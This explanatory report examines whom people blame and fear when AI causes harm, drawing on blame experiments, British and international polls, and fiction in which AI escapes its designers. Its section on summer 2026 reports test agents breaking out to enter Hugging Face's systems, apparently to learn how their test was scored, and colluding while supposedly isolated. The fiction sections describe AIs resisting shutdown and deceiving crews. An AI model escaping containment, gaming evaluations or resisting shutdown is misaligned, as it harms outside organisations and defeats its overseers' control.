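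Lima and colleagues had participants rate the AI and its developer separately. Those who pointed to the AI's own part in the decision blamed it 1.8 points more on the seven-point scale than other participants did, and they also blamed the developer 0.3 points more. People who refused to blame machines tended to blame the developer a little less. Lima and colleagues conclude that blaming the AI did not shift blame away from the developer. Perhaps some people see the two as one party, or hold the developer responsible as they would a boss whose employee did something wrong.

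People who stressed programming blamed the AI 1.0 points less and the developer 0.5 points more. Arguing that a machine only does what its makers tell it to do may therefore increase blame for developers, but believing that the machine acted for itself doesn't seem to reduce that blame much. In one of the three experiments, participants who left the humans out of their explanations seemed to blame the developer slightly less, but the other two experiments did not find this.

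In these experiments, people who blame an AI mostly blame it in addition to others, not instead of them. Blame shifted more in Awad and colleagues' study of cars, where it moved from both the car and its maker to the human at the controls. A company that wants to avoid blame might therefore have more success blaming its customers than its product.

These results may already be out of date. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and had to invent a dog and a favourite film for the AI to make it seem human. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people see AIs as moderately able to plan and act but hardly able to feel. It also cites the case of a Belgian man who believed a chatbot was sentient and sought moral advice from it before he died by suicide. If people find today's chatbots more human than a vaccine program, as the change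 in Americans' metaphors for AI suggests, they may blame chatbots more than Joo's participants blamed the AI.

### Is blaming a machine the same as fearing it?

Blame and fear seem to be separate reactions to AI, as they are to people. Joo asked participants in the vaccine and censorship experiment how much they liked the AI, trusted it and felt threatened by it. The human-like version drew more blame, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers to all three questions. However, the human-like version was described as a man with a dog and a love of hiking, and this friendly description may have offset some of the fear that a more human AI would otherwise cause. Joo's result shows that blame can rise without fear, but not that the two are unrelated.

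People can also fear a machine they hardly blame. Someone who thinks a hospital's program can't be guilty because it only follows instructions may still be terrified of what it will do to the next patient. In a related finding from Lima and colleagues, participants thought it was mainly humans' duty to make sure the AI's decision was correct, even though many also blamed the AI for the harm. Across the three experiments, average ratings of this duty were between 2.7 and 3.3 out of 6 for the AI, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 for the developer and 4.0 to 4.9 for the firm or hospital.

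People's behaviour is no easier to interpret. Lima and colleagues mention that people vandalised automated vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The vandals may have feared the cars, wanted to punish them, or wanted to hurt the companies that owned them.

Blaming one AI may lead people to distrust others. *The AI Double Standard: Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One* (2024) examines "moral spillover", in which people judge a whole group by what one member did. In an earlier study that it cites, participants held a criminal's biological relatives responsible for the crime. A person who reacts this way to a scandal at one AI company might come to distrust every chatbot, including those of careful competitors. They would then distrust AI systems in general, even if the cause was one developer's carelessness.

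### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents, which were supposed to stay inside the test. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

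Anthropic, like OpenAI, was involved in such an incident. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the company's models had entered three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April.

These accounts differ in where they place the blame. Anadolu's headline presents the Claude models as the culprits, but the word "misconfigured" implies an error by the people who set up the test. Fortune's headline in August called the Hugging Face incident a "rogue AI attack", which suggests a system that turned against its makers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated that incident independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the apparent aim was mainly to find out how the test was scored. By that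 account nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. But METR also found that agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which reflects badly on whoever was meant to isolate them.

OpenAI's response fits both explanations. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules and had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. New rules address what developers do, while the pause suggests that the models may need attention too. In September, according to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. He evidently wants to hold the company to account, but this doesn't show whether he fears the company or its AI, because the Senate can't call an AI to testify.

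The obedient-system test gives a clear result here, since agents that did only what OpenAI wanted would have left Hugging Face alone. The trusted-builder test is harder to apply. If a properly sealed test environment would have contained the agents, the harm required both a careless developer and a disobedient system, and fixing either would remove a fear based on the incident. If the best methods now known would not have contained them, better developers would have had the same result, and the incident is a reason to distrust the systems. Two leading companies had similar failures within months, which could mean that the whole industry is careless or that the problem is very hard.

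The British public mostly blamed the company. After reports of the incidents, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility in such cases, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, bringing the total who blamed developers to 70%. People over 65 were more likely than others to blame individuals (21%). YouGov's article uses the phrase "goes rogue", and some scholars fear that such language will shield companies, but few Britons held anyone other than the developers most responsible.

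Blame may also have been unusually easy to assign in the summer's incidents. In the hiring and hospital experiments, one party built the AI and another used it, and participants divided the blame between them. In the summer's incidents, a single company built the system, ran the test and failed to notice what was happening. There was no customer to share the blame, and only 7% of Britons blamed the organisation whose systems the AI entered.

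Their preferred remedies were also aimed at companies. YouGov found that 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, while 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. Someone who distrusts the AI systems themselves could also support the stricter measures, since liability gives companies a good reason to build AI that doesn't escape.

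### What the responsibility polls leave out

Worldwide, people agree less about who should answer for AI's mistakes. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a survey by CARMA, a media-analysis company, in 19 countries in the first half of 2026. Asked which party should bear most responsibility for an AI's mistakes and the harm it does, 33% of respondents named AI companies and developers, more than named any other party.

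| Answer | YouGov, Britain, 2026: most responsible for incidents like these | CARMA, 19 countries, 2026: should be most responsible when AI causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies or developers | 56% | 33% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% | – |
| Businesses that use AI | – | 18% |
| All parties equally | – | 25% |
| Independent experts or individuals | – | 15% |
| Governments or regulators | 8% | 10% |
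| The organisation whose systems the AI entered | 7% | – |
| Don't know | 14% | 5%, left out of the shares above |
| The AI itself | Not among the reported answers | Not among the reported answers |

The 33% understates how many people hold developers at least partly responsible, because another quarter chose to share responsibility equally, and developers would bear part of that. The higher British figure doesn't show that Britons are harsher on AI companies, because YouGov asked about a specific kind of incident, while CARMA asked about any harm or mistake, including those of a bank or hospital that uses somebody else's system.

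Sanchis gives CARMA's sample as 6,300 people, but the numbers listed for each country add up to 6,000. CARMA surveyed 300 or 400 people in each country, with as many in Australia as in Indonesia, which has about ten times the population. Unless CARMA weighted the answers, the 33% total is closer to an average of countries than to the opinion of the world's people.

CARMA also analysed about 6,000 articles from major news outlets in the same months. Of those that assigned responsibility for AI, 35% named governments and regulators and 32% named AI companies. Only 10% of the public put governments first, so people don't appear to be simply repeating what they read. But the comparison is loose, because journalists were mostly writing about who should govern AI's future, while the survey question was about who should answer for a harm.

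Neither column of the table can show how many people would hold the AI itself responsible, because the polls didn't offer it as a choice. A respondent who thought the AI did wrong had to name a human or say that she didn't know. In Joo's survey, the AI got 8% on average when it was one of four choices, so adding it to a poll might not change the order of the answers. But it would let people give that answer if, like 417 people in Lima and colleagues' experiments, they pointed to the machine's own part in the decision.

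CARMA asked people what they felt most strongly about AI and its impact on society. Among those who named a feeling, 33% said trust, 29% excitement and 20% fear or concern. Sanchis doesn't report how the people who put developers first felt about AI, so it's unclear from the published figures whether they were more afraid than everyone else.

American opinion of the companies had worsened by the end of the summer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. The same share said that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. The margin of error was three points.

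The Hugging Face incident may have contributed to this worry, but the poll can't isolate its effect from that of other news. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned earlier that month over the danger of human extinction. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, a difference that chance alone could explain.

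Much of the 73% probably reflects distrust of developers. But people wouldn't worry that companies had failed to prevent serious harm unless they thought AI could cause it. The figure may also include people who believe nobody knows how to make AI safe, and people who mainly want companies to stop criminals from using it.

Neither Reuters/Ipsos nor CARMA reports asking people whether AI would still cause serious harm if its developers did everything they could to prevent it, which is the question behind the trusted-builder test.

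## How do stories portray the designers whose AI escapes?

In the best-known stories about an AI that escapes human control, the designers are usually brilliant and often mean well. Some fail to foresee what their machine will do, while others have fled, died or never appear in the story. The disaster is plainly the designer's fault in some of these stories, but in others the machine is the only villain.

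A novelist or film-maker can spend an hour on the designer's motives or leave the designer out, and so has more influence over whom people blame than a researcher running an experiment on blame.

### Ten stories compared

The table covers ten works from 1818 to 2022. The judgments of the designers are this report's own, and other readers may disagree with some of them. The creature in *Frankenstein* and the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are made of flesh, but both works became models for later stories about machines.

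| Work | Where is the designer when people lose control? | Competent? | Well-meaning? | Who gets most of the blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Victor has run away | Skilled, but gives no thought to what comes next | Mostly, though he also wants glory | Victor, and the people who attack the creature |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | The inventors are dead, but the factory's managers are present | Yes, but one secretly alters the robots | Mostly, though the shareholders want profit | The managers, shareholders and customers |
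| "Little Lost Robot" (1947) | Present | Yes | Susan Calvin is, but her company hides a danger | The company and the government |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | On Earth and never seen | Unclear | Unclear | The computer HAL, with a hint about its orders |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Present | Brilliant, but leaves no way to switch it off | Yes | Charles Forbin and his government |
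| *WarGames* (1983) | In hiding and officially dead | Yes, but leaves a secret way in | Yes | The officials who gave a computer control of missiles |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Never seen | Unknown | Unknown | The computer network Skynet |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | At work on Skynet's forerunner, years earlier | Yes, but copies a chip he doesn't understand | Yes | Miles Dyson, until he destroys his work |
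| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Present, but drunk at the decisive moment | Brilliant and overconfident | No | Nathan Bateman |
| *M3GAN* (2022) | Present | Skilled but rushed | Mostly | Gemma and her employer |

Each of these designers can build something that nobody else could, but is bad at predicting or restraining it. Only Nathan clearly means harm to those around him.

The ten works are famous stories chosen because control fails in them, so they can't show how common each kind of designer is in fiction.

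### Was Frankenstein's crime to make his creature or to leave it?

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor brings his creature to life, sees it open its eyes and runs away. When it finds him and tries to speak, he runs again, and two years pass before they meet again. An essay on Aberystwyth University's website points out that Victor, not the creature, escapes.

The creature teaches itself to speak, but people drive it off wherever it goes. It kills Victor's young brother, then confronts Victor and asks him for a companion of its own kind. Victor agrees, but later fears that the pair will have children and tears up the unfinished female while the creature watches. The creature takes revenge by killing his best friend and his bride.

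The New Atlantis quotes the central claim of "Love Your Monsters", a 2011 essay by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, that Victor's crime was abandoning his creature, not inventing it "through some combination of hubris and high technology". Latour was writing about the environment. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* explains that he thought opponents of genetically modified food, who call it "Frankenfood", had misread the story. He took it to mean that people should raise their technologies as they would raise children. Latour (2015) restated the argument and called Victor's flight hypocritical, because Victor should have come back and made the creature fit to live among others.

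Shelley gave some support to the reading that Latour rejects. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, she wrote that any human attempt to mock the Creator's work would be "supremely frightful". Critics also quote the novel's warning about "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", but that is weaker evidence because the speaker is Victor, who has abandoned his creature and has a motive to blame knowledge instead of himself.

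Physics World raises a different objection. Nothing in the novel suggests that the creature's brain is abnormal, and the creature says that misery turned it from good to evil. Much of that misery came from strangers, such as the villagers who threw stones at it, and Victor couldn't have prevented that even if he had been devoted enough to teach the creature to speak.

Hamilton argues in *Love Your Scapegoats* that the plot of *Frankenstein* would have to change to serve Latour's purpose. In Hamilton's version, Victor is only a nervous assistant who runs away, while the true creator, Professor Waldman, stays and takes great pride in the monster. Latour's advice to love what you create would be useless to Waldman, who already does. An AI executive who is proud of a dangerous product is more like Waldman than Shelley's Victor.

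These readings differ on the trusted-builder test. If Latour is right, a more responsible Victor would have prevented the deaths, and the novel gives readers a reason to distrust designers like him. But replacing Victor with a better man would not solve the problem if nobody should make such a creature.

Hollywood's versions make Victor Frankenstein seem less to blame. They add a demented assistant and a criminal's brain, so the creature's evil seems to come from its nature rather than from Victor's neglect.

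Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* applies Latour's reading to AI. It compares Victor to Elon Musk, who has called AI "our greatest existential threat" and is also working on a way for people to leave Earth for Mars. The comparison fits if the danger comes from neglect. But a designer's attention helps only if the designer knows how to guide the AI, and the central doubt about advanced AI is whether anyone does.

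### What did Asimov mean by the "Frankenstein complex"?

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for what he considered an unreasoning fear of robots. In a passage that the University of Michigan reproduces, he complained that the magazines of his youth always told the same story, in which robots were "created and destroyed their creator". He argued that a sensible manufacturer would build safeguards into a robot, just as knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves.

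Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in a 1942 story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

Others wrote about friendly robots before Asimov, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* points out. Eando Binder's story "I, Robot" appeared in January 1939, before any of Asimov's. Asimov added a profession of competent designers. His robots come from a large company, U.S. Robots, whose experts are usually on hand when something goes wrong and can usually explain it.

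The designers' mistakes are subtle. In "Liar!", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a robot company accidentally makes a robot that can read minds. The robot, Herbie, tells a mathematician that his boss has resigned and gives other people equally welcome news, all of it false. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, finally sees why and tells her colleagues that nothing is wrong with the robot, "only with us". The First Law forbids robots to harm people, and because Herbie can feel people's disappointment, he counts hurt feelings as harm.

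Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot", and the story's plot gives the fear a good deal of support. At a secret research base in space, robots keep rushing into weak radiation to rescue people who are in no danger, and the radiation destroys the robots. The government therefore has a few robots built with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. One of these robots takes an angry remark as an order to get lost and hides among 62 robots that look identical to it.

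Calvin wants to destroy all 63 robots. Her colleague Peter Bogert objects that they cost $30,000 each. She warns him that robots are superior to people in many ways and that only the First Law stops them from resenting human orders. Bogert, amused, tells her she has a Frankenstein complex. But when she tricks the robot into revealing itself, it tries to attack her. The first character Asimov has diagnosed with the complex is the company's own safety expert, and her fear turns out to be justified.

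The public in the story also has good reason to be suspicious. The government has defended robots against their opponents by promising that every robot has an unbreakable First Law. The company broke that promise because the government offered it a fortune and threatened to pass laws against robots if it refused. Both kept the change secret, even from Calvin. Asimov's engineers know exactly how to make a safe robot. The danger comes from managers who lack the integrity to refuse when an important customer wants a less safe one.

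According to the University of Michigan's page, the only evil in Asimov's robot stories comes from humans. Humans do start the trouble in "Little Lost Robot", but once the robot's safeguard is weakened, it becomes dangerous in its own right. Nobody orders it to resent people or to attack Calvin.

### Designers who stay and still lose control

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is the hardest case for Latour's remedy, because the designer, Charles Forbin, never abandons his computer. He builds Colossus to control America's nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can sabotage it. Colossus then discovers a similar Soviet machine and demands a permanent link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it.

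The protections Forbin built into Colossus against saboteurs also prevent him from stopping it. He and his colleagues try to overload the computer and secretly disarm its missiles, and it catches them both times. Early in the film he says *Frankenstein* should be required reading for scientists, so he knows the warning but believes it doesn't apply to him. Colossus does what he built it to do, since it prevents war between the superpowers by ruling both. It isn't obedient in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't stop when he tells it to, but he deliberately designed it so that nobody could stop it.

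Nathan, in *Ex Machina*, also stays with his creation, and his presence makes her want to leave. He runs a search company and builds female robots in a house reachable only by helicopter. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) describes him as a man whose wealth and isolation put him outside the constraints of society, and who uses the robots for sex. Nathan invites a young employee, Caleb, to test whether his latest robot, Ava, has a mind, but the real test is whether she can persuade Caleb to help her escape. She succeeds, and Caleb alters the door locks while Nathan is drunk. Nathan dies trying to stop her.

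A kinder designer would have given Ava less reason to escape. But Ava also leaves Caleb locked in the house, although he has helped her and done her no harm. Viewers who think only of how Nathan treats Ava will see an abused prisoner breaking out, but her treatment of Caleb is some reason to fear her, whoever built her.

The failure in *M3GAN* is more ordinary. Gemma, a toy designer, becomes guardian to her orphaned niece, Cady, but is too busy to look after her. She gives Cady a prototype robot doll with instructions to protect her from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a neighbour's dog and then the neighbour, while Gemma's boss rushes to put the doll on sale. When Gemma admits that she never gave the doll proper rules, it replies that she installed a learning system she barely understood and hoped it would work out the rest.

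Gemma's instruction about emotional harm, like the First Law in "Liar!" eight decades earlier, uses a word that covers more than its designer intended. Herbie's mistake leads only to lies because the First Law also forbids him to hurt anyone else, but Gemma has given her doll one child to protect and little reason to care about other people.

### How often do films show who built the AI?

Cave and Dihal's 2019 analysis covers 300 works, including non-fiction as well as stories, and pairs each of four hopes with a fear. The British survey took its claims from this analysis.

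| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people stop needing each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear. AI gives people power over their enemies as long as they control it, and losing control leads to an uprising. The scheme classifies stories by what happens to people, regardless of who caused it, so a story with a careless designer and one with a blameless designer can both count as "uprising". It also lists dominance as a hope, although it is a hope only for whoever owns the AI and gives everyone else a reason to fear the owner.

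The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with a Cambridge research centre, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, was also a recurring theme of films about AI. The rest of the report summarizes discussions among more than 150 experts at four workshops, so it records informed opinion and is not a systematic review. It concentrates on English-speaking Western culture, but notes that Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or tool. Its example is Tetsujin-28, a giant robot that can't rebel because it works by remote control, so what it does depends on who holds the controls.

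In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave and colleagues started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found 142 that featured AI. Only 86 of these showed or mentioned the AI's maker, and in ten of the 86 the maker was a corporation with no individual scientist in charge. So 66 of the 142 films (46%) never showed or mentioned a particular person who built the AI.

In many of these films, such as *The Emoji Movie*, the AI is friendly and nothing escapes. The researchers were studying the gender of AI scientists, 92% of whom were male, and didn't record whether the designers lost control or deserved blame for it. The count therefore shows that films about AI often leave out the designers, but not that films about rogue AI do so especially often.

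When designers do appear, they are often geniuses, a label Cave and colleagues gave to 38 of the 116 makers. In 19 films, men build human-like machines for private reasons, such as to replace a dead relative, create an ideal lover or copy themselves. The motive matters for trust because a designer trying to replace his dead daughter isn't thinking about what the machine might do to other people.

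The films people remember best may make designers seem absent from AI stories more often than they are. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, found that experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often as an influence on the public, followed by HAL from *2001*. Neither film shows the people who designed its AI. The interviewees associated such stories with evil AI and "invisible programmers". The Royal Society also reports that many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator that has no humans in it.

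### Why do plots need weak or missing designers?

Most of these stories would end early if a capable designer could reach the off switch. The Royal Society's report says that storytelling favours conflict and that a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. It doesn't apply this to designers, but a writer who wants an AI to stay free for most of the story has to remove the designer, the designer's good judgement or the switch.

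Shelley removes the designer by making him run away, and *WarGames* does it by having Stephen Falken fake his death. Drink takes away Nathan's judgement. When the designers or operators are both present and sensible, the writers deal with the switch instead:

- In *Colossus*, the computer is inside a mountain that nobody can enter.
- In *WarGames*, the missile silos would treat the loss of the central computer as an enemy attack and launch.
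- In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators try to pull the plug, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them.
- In *2001*, two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL where it can't hear them, but it reads their lips.

An astronaut eventually reaches HAL's memory and disconnects it piece by piece. HAL's part in the story ends there, as we would expect if this explanation is right, and the last act is about something else.

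Writers also need to make room for a hero. Sarah Connor in *The Terminator* is a waitress, and the hero of *WarGames* is a schoolboy who breaks into a military computer while looking for games. Neither would have much to do if the people who understood the machine were available. Studios also have a financial incentive to imitate earlier films. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films "based on past movies", so a successful film without designers is likely to lead to more films without them.

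An escape plot often needs the designer out of the way, so a missing designer is weak evidence of what the writer thinks about real engineers. How the writer removes the designer is more informative. In *WarGames*, Falken withdraws from the world after his young son dies, which makes him sympathetic. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan drinks himself unconscious in a house full of female androids he has locked up.

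Asimov showed that an AI story doesn't need incompetent designers. He said the Three Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply new plots, so he could keep his experts competent and give them a puzzle to solve. Most of his robot stories are short, though, and end when an expert finds the answer. Such a puzzle would be hard to stretch into a two-hour thriller, which may be why film-makers have more often followed *Frankenstein*.

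### Whom does an absent designer leave to blame?

Audiences blame a designer for being absent when they know he should have been there. Readers of *Frankenstein* see Victor leave and hear from the creature how it suffered as a result. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future blames the coming war on the machines. The film never shows a designer abandoning them, so viewers have only the killer robot to condemn.

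The sequels are useful for comparison because they keep the same fictional machines but add their designers. *Terminator 2* introduces Miles Dyson, an engineer and family man whose research will lead to Skynet. He works from a chip that his company recovered from the first Terminator, and his superiors have told him not to ask where it came from. When Sarah Connor confronts him, he protests that she is judging him for things he hasn't done yet. She answers that men like him built the hydrogen bomb. Dyson accepts enough of her accusation to help destroy his research, and he dies doing it.

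Skynet is as murderous in *Terminator 2* as in *The Terminator*, but in the second film viewers can trace it to a decent man who didn't ask enough questions and a company that discouraged him from asking. Of the four routes to harm, the first film's seems to be an AI acting against its makers' aims, while in the second the same war results from carelessness.

HAL's reputation changes in much the same way. In *2001*, HAL blames an apparent fault on "human error" and then kills most of the crew. Near the end, a recorded message reveals that only HAL knew the mission's real purpose, which hints that its secret orders may have contributed to the killings. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, discovers that officials had ordered HAL to lie to the crew, and that HAL broke down trying to obey them while still reporting truthfully. The blame shifts to the officials, and Chandra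 defends HAL.

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots' designers are dead, but the people who took over from them are villains alongside the robots. The elder Rossum wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, and a younger Rossum, an engineer, used the discovery to make cheap workers. By the time the play begins, their successors are selling robots all over the world. When the rebels surround the factory, the people inside divide the blame among themselves. One manager admits that he secretly made some robots more like people. Another replies that the trouble is how many there are, and that customers demanded them. The builder Alquist blames science, profit and everyone in the room, including himself.

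Binder's "I, Robot" shows that a designer's death can also make an innocent machine look guilty. A heavy object accidentally falls on Dr Link, killing the only person who could have vouched for his robot. His housekeeper assumes that the robot murdered him, and armed men set out to destroy it.

### Have recent films made the developers the villains?

*Mountainhead*, a 2025 television film by Jesse Armstrong, is about four technology founders who spend a weekend at a mountain retreat. One of them owns a social network whose new AI tools let anyone make convincing fake videos, which are setting off massacres and bank runs around the world. Another has an AI that could filter out the fakes, and the other three decide to murder him.

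No AI escapes in *Mountainhead*. The tools do what their users ask, and the harm comes from the people who misuse them and from an owner who knows about the violence but won't withdraw them. Because the tools are already obedient, it would take better founders to prevent almost all of the harm. The film clearly expresses distrust of developers, but it belongs to a different genre from *The Terminator*, so it isn't evidence that stories about rogue machines have changed.

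Guillermo del Toro's *Frankenstein* (2025) is better evidence of a change, because we can compare it with the novel. Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* criticizes the film for dropping the creature's many murders and making Victor responsible for all its crimes. Del Toro also adds a rich man who funds the research and demands at the last minute to have his own mind put into the new body. The creature still kills several sailors who attack it, but Victor is far more clearly the villain than in Shelley's book, which brings the plot close to Latour's reading.

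Other releases from 2025 differ in whether the villain is the AI, its maker or someone else. In *Tron: Ares*, the head of a technology company sends an AI soldier to steal for him. It refuses and becomes the hero, while a second AI soldier follows his orders so single-mindedly that his mother dies. In the series *Alien: Earth*, a young trillionaire moves dying children's minds into artificial bodies and treats the children as property until they lock him up. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, an old-fashioned rogue AI seizes the world's nuclear weapons, and its makers hardly matter to the plot. The main human villain in *M3GAN 2.0* is a campaigner against AI, not a designer or an executive.

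*Mercy* (January 2026) shifts attention to the people who use AI. A detective on trial for murdering his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge, in a court system he helped promote. He is in danger because of the power his own colleagues have given the machine.

Wicked designers aren't new either. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* describes how the inventor Rotwang, in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), tries to spread chaos by building a robot that looks like a young woman. Cave and colleagues found a maker for the AI in 86 films released by 2020, and in 32 of them the maker was a corporation. The writer Ted Chiang thinks the rogue AI has always represented the companies that make it, which would date the change even earlier.

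Recent film-makers have more real executives to copy. A viewer in 1984 probably couldn't have named anyone building AI, while viewers of *Mountainhead* already know of founders like the ones it portrays. But a few titles chosen for their villains can't establish a trend. That would take a count like the one in *Who Makes AI?* that continues past 2020 and also records whether the AI escapes and which characters are blamed.

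## Do these stories change whom people fear?

Films and novels probably influence how people picture AI, but there is little evidence that they make people much more afraid of it. None of the studies below tested whether stories shift fear from AI systems to their developers, or the reverse.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A man may picture the Terminator whenever he hears "AI" and still be relaxed about his bank's chatbot. A woman may leave *Ex Machina* more afraid than before, but of people like Nathan rather than machines like Ava.

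Most of this research predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had knowingly talked to an AI.

### Do people get their picture of AI from films?

In July 2019, 40% of people surveyed in eight countries said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this online survey of 10,005 people by Google and the polling company Ipsos. Respondents could name several sources, and only social media (45%) and television news and commentary (42%) were more common. Just 13% said they had learned about AI by using it. Most Americans had also seen at least one film about AI. In a 2016 CBS News poll cited in the paper, only 19% had seen none of the films on a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

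But few people think of a film first when they hear "artificial intelligence". In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people (2%) named the Terminator or Skynet. In the 2019 British survey, only about 1% mentioned fiction when describing AI.

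These figures probably understate fiction's influence. Another 29% of the Americans mentioned robots, which could mean real ones like factory arms or fictional ones like C-3PO. Of the 1,936 respondents, 56 said that AI would take over or end the world. Because people forget where their ideas come from, some of them may have got that idea from a film they didn't mention.

People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as a danger that could get out of control. People who followed technology news more closely were more likely to describe it that way, but also more likely to describe it as progress. Those who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention science fiction when describing AI. Brewer and colleagues give an odds ratio of 10.02 for this effect, which would mean that each step up a four-step viewing scale multiplied the odds by ten, but their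 coefficient of 0.28 implies a ratio of about 1.3. The 10.02 looks like a different statistic printed in the wrong place.

A short explanation can change how people think of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several definitions of AI, in which 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two best definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to see it as sentient or conscious. If a definition can do that, people don't hold the idea of a conscious machine very firmly, wherever they got it. The change may not last, though, and the test didn't involve fiction.

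Since 2019, people's own use of AI has probably become a much more important source of their ideas about it. Most American adults have now tried a major AI tool, so fewer people have to rely on characters like HAL to imagine what talking to a computer is like. They may still rely on fiction to imagine an AI escaping human control, which hardly anyone has experienced first-hand.

### Do frightening stories make people more afraid?

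Pictures of killer robots from films seem to have little effect on their own. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed people either no images or one of three sets: a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo and the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films; two friendly household robots; or Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. Participants also read a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence about its dangers, both or neither. They then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

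The images made no clear difference to support overall, while the sentences had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read about benefits and 2.41 among people who read about dangers. Neither group differed clearly from people who read no argument, who averaged 2.50. The images mattered slightly when combined with the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read that AI could end humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri and read that AI could solve the world's problems.

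A logo and a photograph are a weak test of fiction's influence because they leave out the story. Someone who doesn't recognise Ultron sees only a metal face. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed the text to understand what the pictures implied about real AI.

In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of science fiction they had seen changed their opinion of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first. On average, the reminder made no significant difference to their opinion of the weapons, as Young and Carpenter report on Good Authority, a political science website.

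Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference either. Carpenter had earlier found the same when she asked about support for the campaign to ban them. She concluded that people fear the weapons because of what they are, not because of the label.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so if they answered the questions about films first. The effect of question order is better evidence of fiction's influence than the link with viewing, because Young and Carpenter assigned the order, while participants chose their own films. But the effect appeared only among the keenest viewers, not in the whole sample, and the study's summary doesn't give its size. Researchers should repeat the study before relying on this result.

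Carpenter also disagreed with the political scientist Michael Horowitz about whether such experiments should include scenarios at all. Horowitz had found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when he described situations in which the weapons were more necessary. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz would have complained if she had used scenarios in which the weapons "turned on their masters". Horowitz replied, also in Duck of Minerva (2016), that he wanted to know how political arguments would change opinion, not what people think without any context. Together, these points suggest that a scenario can change opinion when it gives people a reason to change their minds, which a reminder of *The Terminator* doesn't do.

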